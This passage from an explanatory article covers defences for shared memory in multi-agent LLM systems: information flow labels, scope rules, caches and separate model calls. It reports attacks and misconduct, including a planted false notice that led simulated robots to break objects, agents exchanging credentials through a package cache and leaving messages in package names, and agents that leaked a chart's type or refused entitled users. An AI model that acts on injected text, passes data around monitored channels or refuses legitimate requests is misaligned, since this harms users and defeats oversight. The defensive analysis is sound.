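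With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the set of prompt injection tests that Ji and colleagues also used. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without the policy checks, its task score was 6.3% lower than the basic agent's, and practical attacks succeeded against both. Hiding data therefore makes the agent slightly worse at its work when there are no checks, but lets it complete more tasks when checks would otherwise block its actions. These models are old, so the task scores may differ today, but the code that refuses an action doesn't depend on the model.

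CaMeL, also from 2025, similarly separates the agent's plan from the data it handles. A rule against using numbers from untrusted messages would have blocked the smart lock attack on CaMeL, but also the homeowner's request when the number was genuine.

Later systems apply the idea more widely. Lin and colleagues group PCAS (2026) with CaMeL and FIDES. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information flow control to the command shell, which agents use to run programs. Bhattarai and Vu propose applying information flow control to agents' memory too.

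Costa and colleagues prove a weaker protection than noninterference. If S normally confirms every delivery by email and the software blocks one confirmation, the courier may infer something from the missing email.

### Labels that leave nothing to send

Each item an agent reads can shrink its set of permitted recipients but never enlarge it. Suppose the courier may see 90% of the company's notes, and S reads notes at random. The chance that S is still allowed to email the courier after n notes is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% after ten notes and 0.5% after 50. An agent that works for weeks in one context may end up with no permitted recipients. Starting a fresh context for each delivery avoids most of this problem, as long as S carries over no restricted notes.

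Somebody must then be able to release data. Bhattarai and Vu propose an explicit, logged operation that lowers the data's label. For example, the planner could approve the sentence "please deliver after the 14th" without releasing the customer's record. They aim to keep wrongful blocks below 5% of representative tasks, but this is not a measured result.

Asking a person to approve each release would be tiring, and asking a language model would make the protection depend on its judgement again. *GateMem* (2026) found cases in which an agent withheld a protected medical chart but still revealed its type. In other cases, agents refused people who were entitled to the information. Releasing data in a fixed form, such as a delivery date with no free text, requires less judgement from a person or a model.

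Summaries make release harder because they mix sources. Lin and colleagues point out that a summary needs its own check against every contributing entry, even if each entry has already been checked individually. If the courier may read nine notes but not a tenth, a summary of all ten takes the label of the restricted note. A less strict label would be safe only if the software could show that the restricted note had no influence on the summary. MemLineage (2026) estimates such influence, but its guarantee holds only when the important links score above a threshold.

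A simpler approach is to write each summary from fewer sources. Lin and colleagues' deletion system, LinEra (2026), counts everything the model can see when it writes a summary as a source, and makes the summary unreadable when someone deletes any of those sources. In one test, deleting 1% of the turns in conversations erased 73.0% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. The second figure is close to the probability that random deletion removes at least one of four turns, which is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Scores on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. Restrictive labels would spread from sources to summaries in the same way, so summarising fewer turns at a time should also leave more for agents to share.

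### Writes that may not widen scope

The most useful rule for a shared store applies when an agent writes to it. A new entry may keep or narrow the scope of its sources but never widen it. In symbols, an entry m written from sources s₁ to sₙ must satisfy

readers(m) ⊆ readers(s₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(sₙ),

and the same condition applies to the tasks for which the entry is valid. Its expiry date can't be later than the earliest among its sources. Ding and colleagues call this property "scope non-expansion". Bhattarai and Vu's design enforces it by comparing the destination's scope with the source's label, and denies writes to other users' memory or to a global store by default.

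This rule would have stopped Engram from publishing a fact from Alice's note and kept a colleague's medical appointment out of a team's shared memory. Limits on tasks could have helped with the agent that treated permission to delete a file as permission to send payments, but only if the software had recorded the limit before the agent rewrote the instruction as a general note.

Without exceptions, the rule would also prevent agents from sharing methods learned in private work. The law firm's agents could never tell one another how to file documents in the awkward court system. Publishing a method therefore has to be a separate, deliberate step. Lin and colleagues describe one arrangement in Zep Agent Skills, where each shared method keeps links to the records of the work it came from. The destination controls whether the method is admitted, because evidence that it worked for one team doesn't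 show that another team is allowed to use it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system withdraws the method from search until it is repaired.

### Mirrors, caches and leftovers

Agents can bypass a labelled memory by passing data through a supporting service that carries no labels. For example, OpenAI's agents exchanged credentials through a package cache, without needing a memory store.

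A read-only mirror offers a fixed set of packages chosen by an administrator. Agents can download from it but can't upload files or create folders. It also must not fetch missing items on request, because agents could then leave messages in the stored names of those items, as some did in July. However, an agent that needs a package outside this set must wait for an administrator to add it.

A separate cache for each run allows more freedom but repeats downloads. If 1,000 runs each need the same 2 gigabytes of packages, they download 2,000 gigabytes in total instead of 2. An operator can avoid most of the repeated downloads by keeping common packages in a shared read-only mirror and giving each run a small private cache that is deleted when the run ends.

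Some services also cache a model's answers and return them when a new question closely resembles an old one. If two customers both ask "When does my contract end?", the second might receive the first customer's date. tianpan.co recommends including the customer's identity in the key the cache uses to look up answers, and checking every caching layer, including any that a framework added without the developer's knowledge.

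Caches of a model's internal calculations, which save it from processing the same text twice, are less visible than stored text. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which reusing these calculations sometimes led to different decisions than recomputing them from the same text, because the saved version retained information from its original context. Checking the visible text would miss this influence, so the saved calculations need a label that covers everything in that context.

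Expiry dates limit how long a later agent can use leftover data. Deleting files every night would have removed the key material left in OpenAI's cache, but OpenAI would still have had to replace the key in case an agent had copied it elsewhere.

Deleting one entry may leave its contents elsewhere. *MemLeak* (2026), a study unrelated to Mudgal and colleagues' experiment of the same name, deleted facts about users along with the images tagged to them. The researchers could still reconstruct 18.3% of the facts from the remaining texts and 12.0% from the remaining images. Choosing images for deletion by their meaning, rather than by their tags, reduced the second figure to 2.0%. Lin and colleagues' rules for backups require software that restores an old copy to apply all later deletions and access changes to it.

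### Separate model calls

Agents may also share a single call to a model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this with two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, that had to put food in a fridge. One call received both robots' observations and chose an action for each. The researchers added a false notice to Alice's observations, saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and telling the robots to break them. Bob acted on the notice in three of five runs, although it wasn't in Bob's observations. When each robot had its own call, Bob acted on it in none of five runs.

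If separate calls made no difference, all three affected runs would still fall in the same group of five about one time in six. Other runs add evidence that separate calls matter. Bob acted on the notice in all five earlier runs with a shared call, and the notice affected neither of Alice's teammates in five runs with three robots and separate calls. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini in one simulated kitchen, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

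With separate calls, Alice's harmful actions rose from an average of 0.8 per run to 4.4, because the shared call had assigned most of them to Bob. The robots still shared a memory. The researchers wrote another notice for Alice, claiming that the egg was contaminating the food Bob had to move. The claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasoning in four. In one, Bob finished the task and then broke the egg. Separate memories would stop claims from spreading this way, but the robots could then no longer tell each other what they had found. Nagaraja and colleagues did not test separate memories.

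### What each defence costs

| Defence | Lost collaboration | Computing | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Agents can't find one another's notes | A separate index and log for each store | Sending each request to the right store |
| Shared store with an ownership rule | Low if the recorded scopes are right | A filter on every search | Keeping the rule on every path |
| Labels on data | Some messages wait for release | Quick checks, and extra model calls for hidden data | Assigning labels, writing policies and approving releases |
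| Separate caches and model calls | Agents see less of one another's work | Repeated downloads and calls | Deleting leftovers |

Separate stores need more computing resources as the number of users grows. A company with 50 employees can give each of them a separate store. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes a memory service for the 400 million users of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. If each user's store needed even one megabyte for its own index and logs, the stores would take up 400 terabytes before anyone saved a memory. A pooled store avoids this overhead but scatters each user's entries among everyone else's. Some databases offer a compromise, keeping each user's entries together and building a separate search index for each user inside one large store.

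The amount of collaboration lost depends more on what the store contains, and is much smaller for passwords than for the general memories in SAFE-Mem. Filters can also exclude useful entries. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, searches limited to one group of agents missed a seventh of the entries they should have found.

Labels need the most upkeep because people have to keep them accurate as jobs and projects change. When an employee leaves a project, someone has to change the labels on its files, and the software has to update every summary made from those files. A small company could reduce this work by labelling only its most sensitive records and checking only the actions that send data outside the company. R and S could then share notes about deliveries freely, and the planner would have to approve an email only when S had read something that came from a customer's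 record.
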